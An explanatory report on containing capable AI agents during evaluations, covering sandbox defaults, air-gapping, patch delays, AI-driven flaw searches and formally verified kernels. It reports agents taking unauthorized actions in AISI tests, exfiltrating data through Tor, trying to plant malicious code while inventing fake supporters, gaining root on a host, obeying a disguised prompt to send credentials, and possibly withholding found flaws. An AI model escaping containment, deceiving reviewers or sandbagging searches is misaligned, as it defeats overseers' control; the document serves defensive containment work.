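Inspect's current documentation is more specific, but some of the tool's defaults are easy to override by accident. If the user supplies no Docker Compose file, Inspect generates one that blocks all network access. A custom file replaces the generated one, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so a user who adds a memory limit and forgets to repeat the network setting will connect the agent to the internet. Inspect also denies Docker sandboxes write access to host directories, because an agent could use it to change the settings of later tests. It doesn't check for privileged containers or exposed Docker sockets, the two mistakes that models exploit most easily, and it leaves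 security updates to the user.

METR's platform has two isolation levels, "strict" and "standard". At "strict", containers run without special privileges, on gVisor or in a microVM, and can connect only to what the evaluation's settings allow. They can reach a site permitted by name only on the two standard web ports. If the platform can't apply one of these controls, it doesn't start the evaluation. But unless the operator has chosen otherwise, the default level is "standard", which usually means an ordinary container.

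METR also offers a microVM with no network card. Its web traffic goes through a proxy outside the virtual machine, so an agent with root in the guest cannot add destinations. The platform records everything that crosses the boundary and shuts the machine down after about 8 GiB, which would also limit how much an agent could smuggle out.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. Testers should confirm the network settings before each evaluation and have the model try to escape before the real runs begin, ideally inside a second sandbox. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally, and its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default.

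| Published rules | Isolation | Network | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect's generated Docker sandbox | Ordinary container | None | A custom file can restore internet access |
| METR's strict level | gVisor or a microVM | Only what the evaluation allows | GPU tasks, if allowed, use the host's kernel |
| Anthropic's rules for testers | "Hardened sandbox", type not specified | Only the model's own API | Internet access by exception |

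Besides moving to microVMs, OpenAI imposed stricter controls on infrastructure settings after the July incident, InfoQ (2026) reports.

Testers usually remove one layer of protection in dangerous-capability tests by deliberately switching off the model's own cyber safeguards. OpenAI notes that the models behind the Hugging Face attack also ran without the system prompts and automatic review used in its products. An operator should leave such protections out of the calculation for these tests, even if they work well in the released product.

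### The disagreement over disconnection

Supporters of disconnection argue against relying on software alone to contain a capable model. The events of 2026 are good evidence for this, since models broke out of a fully updated virtual machine and found several new flaws in the proxy that was meant to keep them offline. Removing the network cable adds a barrier that has no code to attack. It also lowers β, because that barrier shares no kernel, supplier or password with the other layers.

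Critics reply that a test without internet access can be much less useful. AISI used to allow access in its cyber tests because a human attacker would have it and agents needed to download tools. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. Nine of those ten runs used Claude Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. No agent escaped its virtual machine or tried to.

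Local copies of the tools would have met the need for downloads. Realism is a stronger reason to allow internet access, because a test without it may understate what a model could do online. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is building finer controls that should preserve some of the realism.

Another objection is that data must still cross the air gap. People or USB drives carry tasks, packages and models in and results out, so each transfer acts as a small network connection. Researchers have also shown that disconnected computers can leak data through sound, light, radio emissions and other physical signals. These channels are generally slow and need a receiver nearby, so ordinary transfers are the bigger risk for most laboratories.

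People are also a channel. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An agent on a disconnected machine could try a similar trick by putting a plausible command in its results for someone to run on another machine. Reviewing every transfer by hand may not prevent this for long. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Still, people sometimes stop what software lets through. In AISI's incident, the project's maintainer refused the malicious code.

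These objections show that disconnection can fail, but they are a poor reason to leave a sandbox online when its task doesn't need the internet. For most evaluations, an operator can get much of the benefit by giving the sandbox no network route out, supplying packages as local copies, and calling the model from a program outside the sandbox. When a developer that holds the weights turns off a model's safeguards to test its ability to attack software, it should go further and run the tests on separate, disconnected machines. Staff should move only results off those machines, in a simple, fixed format, and should never use a connected computer to run anything the agent wrote.

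## Finding and patching flaws before a model uses them

Separate machines and closed networks still run kernels and hypervisors that contain flaws, so an operator also has to keep finding and fixing those flaws. It has to install fixes quickly for known flaws, like the one that gave OpenAI's agents root on a worker machine. To find undiscovered flaws, like those the package proxy had, it has to search its own software with the strongest model available before relying on that software to contain the model.

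### How a fix reaches a machine

A fix usually starts with a private report to the project that maintains the software. The project releases a patch, and a Linux distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu packages it. The sandbox's developer then adopts the new version. Finally, the operator installs it and restarts whatever is still running the old code.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured patching delays in their comparison of five sandbox products. For the source projects runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, 23 of 24 published flaws had a fixed release on the day they were announced. The exception, a runc flaw that had returned after an earlier fix, took 26 days. These figures are weak evidence of how fast the developers work, because the finder and the project normally keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready.

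The products built on that software varied much more:

| Product | How it chose its version in May 2026 | Known exposure |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Every release contains the latest code | None for operators who follow the releases |
| Daytona | Took runc from Docker's own packages | None, all recent runc fixes were present |
| microsandbox | Updated libkrun every one to three months | None known, since libkrun has no published flaws |
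| E2B, run by the customer | Same Firecracker version for 399 days | A serious memory flaw, for at least 44 days |
| E2B, run by the company | Not public | Customers cannot check |
| arrakis | Same Cloud Hypervisor version for 471 days | Two flaws, for at least 90 and 7 days |

The version of Cloud Hypervisor that arrakis used was 471 days old, but arrakis was exposed to the two published flaws for much less time than that. Cloud Hypervisor's developers made 12 releases in those 471 days, two of them with security fixes. The arrakis developers had written the version number into an installation script and had no automatic way to update it.

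Firecracker's developers released their fix for the security flaw on April 7, 2026. E2B published two newer builds of Firecracker in May, but its default setting used neither. One of the builds repaired an unrelated problem with saving and restoring virtual machines, but an operator who looked only at its date could easily have assumed that it contained the security fix.

Products with strong isolation aren't necessarily patched promptly. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five products but an up-to-date runtime, while arrakis used a microVM with two known flaws.

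Linux distributions can also keep a fix from reaching servers. For the three runc escapes disclosed in November 2025, Ubuntu marked its ordinary runc package "Ignored — backport too intrusive". A backport is a fix adapted to an older version of the software. Docker's packages did contain the fixes, so a server using Ubuntu's package could have no updates available and still be vulnerable, while one using Docker's was protected. Andronchik and Lokhmakov at first assumed that Daytona used Ubuntu's package, and corrected their result after reading Daytona's installation instructions.

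The last delay is on the operator's own machines. A fix to the Linux kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, and a microVM that is already running keeps its old monitor until it stops. When OpenAI checked the fixes from a security drive across its own systems, it found that some patches engineers had merged were not yet running. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the median wait elsewhere is 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting.

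A laboratory should be able to do much better, because most sandboxes are short-lived. It can stop sending new work to a machine, let the current tasks finish, and replace the whole system image. It should then check which versions of the kernel and monitor are running, since the package list shows only what is on disk.

### Fixes that nobody labels

Distributions that value stability add security fixes to their current version and leave most other changes for the next major one. This works only if someone has labeled a fix as security-related, which is why the fully updated Debian host in the Trail of Bits test still had two flaws that developers had already fixed.

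The security researcher Roi Nisimi calls such cases "backport gaps". *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) says he systematically looks for security fixes that are on a project's main branch but missing from its released versions. Bressers adds that this used to be very hard and is now very easy.

gVisor shows a related problem. Its developers released fixes for four flaws between 165 and 458 days before anyone published a CVE for them. Operators who followed gVisor's releases were safe long before the announcement. Those on an older version had no warning, although the repair was in public code for anyone to study.

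A fix often shows where the flaw was, and models have made it much easier to work backward from the fix to the flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a case reported by Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. He opened a fix for public review in August and within minutes saw probes for that exact bug in a live server's logs. His own agents could also find the exploit from a rough description of the problem. This is a single case, and the probes may have come from someone who already knew about the flaw, but the result with the agents doesn't depend on who sent the probes.

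An experiment on Firefox provides better evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and got partway to an exploit 29 more times by gaining control of the processor's registers. Mozilla had already fixed all the flaws in the next version of the browser, so the experiment measured the danger to someone who is one release behind.

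An operator should install the newest maintained release of the few components a guest can reach (mainly the kernel, the monitor, the container runtime and the network libraries) without waiting for a security notice. The rest of the host can stay on a stable distribution. An operator can also give a model the exact source code of both the host's version and the newest one, and ask which changes fix flaws a guest could exploit. An agent inside the sandbox could make the same comparison if it knows the host's version.

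### How many known flaws are open at once

The average number of published flaws that are still open on a machine depends on how often new ones appear and how long the operator takes to install each fix:

average open flaws = usable flaws published per year × average delay in days ÷ 365

Suppose that 12 flaws a year become public that a guest in this sandbox could use.

| Delay | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
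|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1 | 9% |
| 30 days | 1.0 | 63% |
| 87 days | 2.9 | 94% |
| 471 days | 15.5 | Almost 100% |

The averages assume only that the rate and the delay stay roughly steady. For a version that nobody updates, like the one in arrakis, 15.5 is the number of missing fixes on day 471, and that number keeps growing. The chances in the last column also assume that flaws appear independently, but flaws come in clusters, as Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia did in spring 2026. Clustering doesn't change the averages, but it makes several flaws more likely to be open at once.

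The calculation counts time from when a flaw becomes public, so it leaves out flaws that an agent discovers for itself or recognizes from an unlabeled fix. It also needs the mean delay, but the 87 days from Moody's is a median. The mean is probably longer because some machines go unpatched for years, and an agent in a cluster needs only one such machine.

Whether 12 a year is realistic depends on the sandbox. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes CloudLinux's chief executive, Igor Seletskiy, as saying that one or two flaws a year used to give root access across several Linux distributions or versions. In 2026, at least nine published Linux flaws could have helped a guest escape: the three from spring, the one OpenAI's agents used in July, four in KVM, and PwnEscape. No single sandbox was exposed to all nine, so 12 is probably too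 high for a well-configured microVM.

That figure may soon be too low for containers. If fixes for the 948 flaws that OpenAI exploited come out over a year, and a stripped-down host exposes its containers to only 5% of them, those alone would add up to about 47 usable flaws a year. A three-day delay in installing each fix would leave 0.4 flaws open at any time, on average. To get back to 0.1, the operator would have to install each fix within about 18 hours.

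Patching that fast leaves little time to test updates. An operator can install each update on a few machines first and on the rest some hours later. The operator can also pause the runs most likely to attack the sandbox until the fix is in place, which loses computing time but removes the exposure. Disabling the vulnerable feature is often quicker than either, as it was for Copy Fail.

### Searching the stack before a model runs on it

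Installing patches quickly does not fix flaws that only the contained model knows about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A laboratory about to confine such a model should expect it to find any flaw that an equally strong search would have found.

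OpenAI says it searches its own systems for flaws in an operation it calls the Defense Factory. The operation began with a drive by more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas, and staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents now list the systems, look for flaws, try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy of the system, find the team responsible, and write a patch. People review important changes and check the deployed fixes.

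| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | 37% of findings repeated another one |
| Reproducing findings on running software | 19.5% reproduced |
| Checking the findings that passed validation | 0.81% were false positives |
| Assigning each flaw to a team | 90.6% of assignments accepted |
| Watching fixes after release | 0.53% rolled back |

Not all of the 80% of findings that failed to reproduce were mistakes. Setting up a working copy of an internal service was a bottleneck, and OpenAI had to learn to distinguish false findings from tests that could not run. In the Linux search, where the software needs only a virtual machine to run, agents reproduced about three-quarters of the candidates. A laboratory can therefore save time by building reproducible copies of its sandbox hosts, package proxy and gateways before it starts searching.

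The model best able to find flaws in the containment code is the new one, which nobody has contained yet. A laboratory can start with the strongest model it already trusts in its current sandbox and fix the flaws that model finds. It can then run an early version of the new model on separate, disconnected machines that hold only the source code and test copies. Staff should fix the flaws the new model finds before moving it to the ordinary sandboxes. Models improve during training, so one search at the start of a long run is not enough.

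A model might also withhold a flaw it has found. Planting known flaws in the code tests whether the search is working, although a model could report those and withhold one more useful for escape. Searching the code with another developer's model provides a partial check.

### What happened to the AI-generated reports and patches

People searching privately for flaws still send much of what they find to a small number of volunteers and company engineers, because the flaws are mostly in shared open-source code. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that more projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are opening a private channel for reporting flaws, and that researchers are using it at record scale.

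Linux has had the largest load. With nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities in a single release, maintainers told a reporter they were "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* says most of these are lower-priority flaws, often in old or obscure drivers. But a maintainer still has to read each report, so an urgent fix may wait behind hundreds of minor ones.

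Several programs try to reduce this burden by doing more of the work before a maintainer hears about a flaw:

- OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits on June 22, 2026. Besides checking the findings, its security engineers help to write the patches.
- GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how it reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, or about 16 per project.
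- Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced together with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gave selected companies and open-source maintainers early access to the model so that they could search and repair their own code.

Glasswing began with a long backlog, since almost none of the flaws Mythos Preview had found had been patched. A maintainer who has the model still needs to understand each change, but can choose when and where to search.

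OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports, and says the maintainers are patching quickly. By the end of the analysis, the kernel contained 61 fixes, covering 6% of the 948 flaws. That percentage doesn't show how often maintainers accept OpenAI's patches, because they may still have been reviewing others, and someone else may have written some of the 61 fixes. Calculating an acceptance rate would require knowing how many patches OpenAI submitted and how many the maintainers merged unchanged, rewrote or rejected.

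*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. Maintainers may therefore receive several reports and competing patches for one flaw. The overlap should also concern operators, because public discussion of an unfixed flaw gives an agent with internet access a starting point for exploiting it.

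Engineers rolled back 0.53% of AI-written patches to OpenAI's own systems, or about one in 190, which is the best published figure for how often such patches have to be undone. At that rate, an operator who installs 100 patches has a 41% chance of having to undo at least one. Kernel patches may need rolling back more often, because they have to work on hardware and workloads that the author cannot test. The rate also excludes faulty patches that nobody noticed.

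A fix that breaks nothing may still leave part of the flaw in place. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers are finding a growing share of fixes that are incomplete or can be bypassed. This has also happened in gVisor, an isolation tool. Its developers replaced a weak random-number generator in its network code in 2023, but in April 2026 they had to extend the repair to five more places that still used the old one. Before closing an issue, an operator should have a model try to defeat the fix and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

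### The dispute over whether the flaws will run out

Some defenders hope that AI search will remove flaws faster than developers add them, until few are left. OpenAI makes a similar argument for acting now. Defenders have the source code of their own systems, and they can use the newest models while most attackers have only weaker open-weight models. OpenAI calls this head start the "defender's window". The price of finding a root flaw in Linux, exploiting it and drafting a patch also fell by more than half between July and October 2026.

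The kernel's figures make the hope look plausible. Developers are fixing nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, and with five or six releases a year, that comes to 10,000 to 12,000 a year. If they still introduce 2,500 to 3,000 a year, as the older figures suggest, the number remaining falls by at least 7,000 a year. Even if the kernel has 14,000 flaws, the upper estimate, they would be gone in about two years. If developers are still fixing close to 2,000 per release at the end of 2028, either the kernel had many more flaws than estimated or developers are adding them faster than the older figures suggest.

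The main objection is that fixing "all the flaws" has so far meant fixing only those the current model can find. In October, OpenAI exploited hundreds of flaws that the July search had missed in mostly the same code. Defenders can also lose an advantage quickly. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, then reported one month later that Mythos Preview could do both. Meanwhile, developers keep adding code, and each public fix helps attackers exploit machines that don't have it yet.

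The defender's window also helps less with containment than with ordinary security. A bank may face attackers whose models are months behind its own. But the model in a laboratory's sandbox is as strong as any the laboratory can use to find flaws, so the laboratory gains nothing from the lag between the best models and open-weight ones. Its advantages are that it can search first, spend more, and give its searchers source code and test machines that the contained model lacks.

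Repeated searches of code that nobody has changed would do most to settle the dispute:

| Measurement | If the flaws are running out | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| The same model searches the same code again | Few new flaws | Many new flaws |
| A stronger model searches the same code | Few new flaws | Many new flaws |
| The same model searches only code added since | Fewer flaws than developers fix in that time | As many as they fix, or more |
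| Two independent searches of the same code | Mostly the same flaws | Mostly different flaws |

If the same model searches again and finds few flaws, it may only have reached its own limit, so searching with a stronger model is the more important test. OpenAI's runs in July and October came close to this test, but developers changed the kernel between the two.

The overlap between two searches also gives an estimate of the total, by a method that biologists use to count animals:

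total flaws ≈ flaws in first search × flaws in second search ÷ flaws found by both

OpenAI exploited 166 flaws in its July search and 948 in its October search. If the October search found all 166 flaws from July, the estimated total would be 948, and almost none would be left to find. If it found only half of them, the estimated total would be about 1,900. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Since any two searches tend to find the same easy flaws, the true total is probably higher. A third of OpenAI's flaws were already under public discussion, which suggests, by the same reasoning, that everyone else had found at most about a third of the flaws a strong model could exploit.

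On this evidence, Linux as a whole is unlikely to run out of exploitable flaws soon. A small monitor that changes slowly is more likely to, because each new model can search all of it with little compute. An operator can measure progress by keeping a fixed copy of the monitor and the host code behind it, having every new model search that copy, and recording how many new flaws each one finds. If several successive models find no new flaws but do find most of those that staff planted to test them, the operator has some reason to think the next model will find few.

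## What has been proved about verified kernels and hypervisors

Formal verification can show, within limits, that no flaws remain in a kernel, which searching for flaws cannot do. It is a computer-checked mathematical proof that code meets a precise specification. Researchers have verified a few small kernels and the isolation code of a few hypervisors this way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered one such component to its cloud customers since June 2026.

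### A proof about one page of memory

Formal verification proves that a program's code, called the implementation, behaves only in ways its specification allows. A program called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof.

Suppose a hypervisor divides memory into pages and must never map one guest's page into another guest. It keeps a table for each guest, listing the pages that the guest can reach, and it records an owner for each page. The specification could be a single rule:

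if guest *g*'s table contains page *p*, then *g* is the owner of *p*

A page has at most one owner, so under this rule no page can appear in two guests' tables.

The code has two functions. "Map" checks that a page has no owner, records the guest as its owner, and adds the page to the guest's table. "Unmap" removes the page from the table and clears the owner.

Testers can try these functions on many cases but not all. With four guests and 1,000 pages, each page is either free or owned by one of the four, which allows 5^1000 arrangements, a number with 699 digits. A proof covers all of them in two steps. The first shows that the rule holds when the machine starts, with every table empty. The second shows that if the rule holds before a call to either function, it still holds afterward. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of calls, whether or not anyone has tested it.

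Suppose a programmer writes "unmap" so that it clears the owner but leaves the page in the table. The function might pass a simple test, but the next call to "map" could give the page to a second guest while the first can still reach it. The proof would fail at "unmap", because the table would contain a page with no owner.

Even a correct proof of this rule leaves gaps. The rule doesn't require the hypervisor to erase a page before reusing it, so a guest might read what the previous owner left there. The processor also keeps copies of recent table entries in a cache called the TLB, and a guest could keep using an old entry if the code failed to clear it. A network card might write to the page without going through the guest's table. The first gap is a weakness in the specification, while the other two violate assumptions about the hardware.

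### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the code that has to run with full privileges. File systems, device drivers and network code run outside it as ordinary programs, so an attacker who takes over one of them does not control the kernel. Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) described the first verified version, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. The kernel now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, an overview by one of its creators. Linux is about 3,000 times as large.

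Heiser reports that the original seL4 proof took 200,000 lines to verify 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. It took 11 person-years, not counting the tools that other projects can reuse. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, says in its *Fact Sheet* that the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines with later additions.

Heiser also says that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A component the size of Firecracker is roughly ten times as large as seL4, so verifying it would take 1,100 person-years if the specification grows in proportion to the code. Splitting it into ten separate modules of equal size would reduce that to 110, but real modules depend on one another, so the saving would be smaller. AI may change how much effort verification takes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude has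 already written proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

The team finished the central proof on July 29, 2009. It establishes functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what the specification says and nothing else. This rules out buffer overflows, null pointer errors and memory leaks in the verified code, because the specification allows none of the behavior they would cause.

But a kernel can follow its specification and still let programs interfere with each other, if the specification permits it. The team therefore also proved that the specification enforces isolation. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes these proofs, along with a proof of the fastpath, a shortcut through the kernel for the most common messages between programs.

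The security theorems depend on capabilities, which are tokens that give a program particular rights to one object, such as a page of memory. A program without a capability for an object cannot use it. The theorems cover three properties:

- **Integrity.** A program cannot change data unless its capabilities allow it.
- **Availability.** A program cannot interfere with other programs' use of their resources. For example, a program that wants the kernel to create a new object has to supply the memory for it, so it cannot exhaust the kernel's memory.
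- **Confidentiality.** A program cannot learn other programs' information without authorization.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains the conditions on these theorems. Integrity doesn't hold if the system's designer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. Some configurations include a verified tool that sets up the capabilities from a written description, which guarantees that the system starts as described. The designer could still write the wrong description, so a proof doesn't eliminate misconfiguration.

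The last part of the chain connects the C code to the machine code that the processor runs. GCC, the compiler that seL4's developers use, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. For some configurations, a separate set of tools proves that the machine code has the same meaning as the C code, so operators of those configurations don't need to trust the compiler.

### Processors and settings that the seL4 proofs cover

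Developers can build seL4 in many configurations, but most of the proofs apply to only a few. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with proofs the Foundation announced later.

| Configuration | Can run virtual machines | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Proof extends to machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
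| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an additional tool |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time scheduling | No | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Yes, without the fastpath | No | No |

On ordinary x86 servers (the last row), the C code has a proof of functional correctness, but there is no proof that it isolates programs. If support for virtual machines is turned on, the proof doesn't cover the kernel at all.

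64-bit Arm is the only seL4 configuration with both hypervisor support and a full set of security proofs. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the proofs in 2026. The work brought virtual processors into the security proofs for the first time, according to an abstract from the seL4 Summit (2026). Before this work, nobody had proved that seL4 keeps two virtual machines apart, although it had been able to run them for years.

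All the proofs apply to a single processor core, but a server may have more than a hundred. Heiser says work is under way on a multikernel version, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

The real-time scheduler limits how much processor time each program can use, which would stop one guest from starving another. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* sets a target of the third quarter of 2027 to finish verifying these extensions. The people writing the proofs have already found several of the problems fixed in the July 2026 release.

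### CertiKOS and SeKVM

Verifying a kernel for several cores is harder because the cores' steps can interleave. In the earlier example, two cores might run "map" on the same page at the same time, both see that it has no owner, and both hand it out. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make one core wait for another, but a proof has to cover every order in which the cores might take their steps.

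In *CertiKOS* (2016), Gu and colleagues at Yale described a kernel of 6,500 lines of C and assembler that runs on ordinary multicore x86 machines. They divided it into layers and proved that each function meets its specification whatever the other cores are doing, as long as those cores follow the rules for using locks. It was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel in which many small locks protect separate pieces of data. The proof shows that formal verification can handle multiple cores, although verified seL4 is limited to one. But CertiKOS is a research kernel, and few programs or devices work with it directly.

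SeKVM adapts KVM, a hypervisor that people already use. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, considered KVM too large to verify, so they moved the code that controls access to memory into a core of about 3,800 lines. The core runs at the level that Arm processors reserve for hypervisors. The rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel run at a less privileged level and can't change the memory tables directly. The team proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of every virtual machine's data, even if an attacker controls the host's entire Linux kernel.

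The original proof assumed that all cores see changes to memory in the same order, which Arm processors do not guarantee. In a second paper the same year, Tao and colleagues extended the proof to processors that reorder memory operations.

SeKVM's guarantee covers only part of what a laboratory needs to contain an AI agent. It protects virtual machines from each other and from the host, while the laboratory mainly wants to protect the host and the outside network from a virtual machine. The ITScape flaw gave guests root on Arm hosts. If an agent found a similar flaw in the part of KVM outside SeKVM's verified core, it would control the host's Linux but could not read the other guests' memory. Linux still runs the network card, so the agent could probably reach the internet even though the proved guarantee still held.

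### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS uses a similar division. Its Nitro hypervisor runs customers' virtual machines, and the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component beneath it written in Rust, controls which memory each virtual machine can reach. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the component to researchers in December 2025. AWS later made it generally available on all its servers with Graviton5, an Arm processor that it designed. InfoQ (2026) cites a report that these are the first machines in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation between virtual machines.

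The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* reports that the existing hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines and allocates resources to them, while the engine checks and controls any action that involves a guest. The engine's proof has more than 330,000 lines, longer than seL4's original proof.

AWS engineers designed the Nitro Isolation Engine for verification from the start and used Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that the seL4 team used. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (PLDI, 2026), a conference tutorial outline, says that they verified functional correctness and isolation. It calls the approach "total verification", which usually means the proof also shows that every operation eventually finishes.

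AWS calls its isolation engine, which was verified using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. That wording could mislead customers, because the proof covers only the isolation component and not the larger hypervisor above it. If the proof and its assumptions hold, an agent that took over the rest of the hypervisor still couldn't read other customers' memory. The proof doesn't cover what such an agent could do over the network.

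AWS's result is also harder for outsiders to check than seL4's. Anyone can download seL4's code and proofs, run the checker, and read the exact theorem and its conditions. Public information about the Nitro engine comes mostly from AWS's own announcements, talks and tutorials. AWS has a strong commercial reason to get the isolation right, but a customer who wants to know whether the proof covers, say, several cores working at once would have to ask the company.

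seL4 has been in use for longer, mostly outside data centers. Heiser lists national security systems, an aircraft communication system, and electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO. A cloud version may follow. The company Neutrality is building Atoll, a hosting platform that extends seL4's proof to isolation between customers on ordinary servers, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports.

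### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which seL4's theorems apply. Any kernel would need most of these conditions, but few other projects publish such a precise list.

The proof assumes that some of the kernel's own code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines of assembler, with a similar amount on other processors, that handle entry to and exit from the kernel and control the hardware directly, including the caches and the TLB. The proof also assumes that the kernel has loaded and reached a correct starting state, so it does not cover about 1,200 lines of startup code.

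seL4's proof that programs can't reach each other's memory is complete, but the verification of the kernel's own memory access is weaker. That access depends on the same page tables, and the team identified by hand the conditions it needs to work normally. The proof assistant checked those conditions but could not check that the list was complete.

The proof also assumes that a computer has no devices capable of direct memory access, or that any such devices access only the memory they should. Someone has to verify the driver of each such device as well, or the proof no longer applies. These devices include every GPU and nearly every fast network card. An IOMMU would normally restrict their memory access, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers the IOMMU.

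A proof about a kernel holds only if the hardware matches the proof's model of it. Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws made public in 2018, let programs read memory they weren't allowed to access. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed out in a July discussion among security developers that "formal proofs didn't defend from Spectre and Meltdown". He added that a proof about an operating system is unlikely to cover the firmware in the machine's devices. He is right on both points. Like the developers of unverified kernels, seL4's developers had to add protections against both flaws, which they did in the x86 version, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases*.

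The firmware that starts a server is another weak point. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (November 2026) describes a flaw that an internal research model helped find in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic warned that the fix could take months to reach the machines in use. If a verified kernel ran on one of those machines, its proof would still assume that the firmware was sound.

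A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, such as Rust's, unless someone checks the compiler's output. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that Anthropic, while testing how well AI finds logic errors, found unknown flaws in the Rust compiler and in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware at startup.

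Finally, seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing. When a program reads memory, the processor keeps a copy in a cache, and another program can sometimes infer what the first was doing by timing its own reads. A team at the University of New South Wales is trying to verify a defense called time protection, but Sison was still describing obstacles to the verification in June (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, 2026). Timing affects only confidentiality. An agent could use it to steal a password from another guest or to pass messages to an agent elsewhere on the machine, but not to overwrite the kernel.

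### Flaws found at the edges of the proofs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) is the best-known study of bugs in verified software. It covers distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate, rather than kernels. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three of these systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results.

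"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols, although the researchers looked for bugs there. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system, three were mistakes in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers then built a testing tool that concentrates on these boundaries and could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. Testing therefore complements proof, since a tester can skip the proved code and concentrate on what surrounds it.

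seL4's release notes contain a similar record for a kernel. The table lists flaws from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Fixed in | Location of the flaw | Did it affect verified configurations? | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Interrupts for virtual machines on multicore Arm | No | Kernel crash |
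| November 2025 | Records of virtual processors on x86 | No | Kernel crash |
| July 2026 | Entry into a virtual machine on 64-bit x86 | No | Control of the kernel |
| July 2026 | Cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm | Yes | Crash of the whole system |
| July 2026 | Switching between programs on Arm in hypervisor mode | Yes | Changes to one register of another guest |

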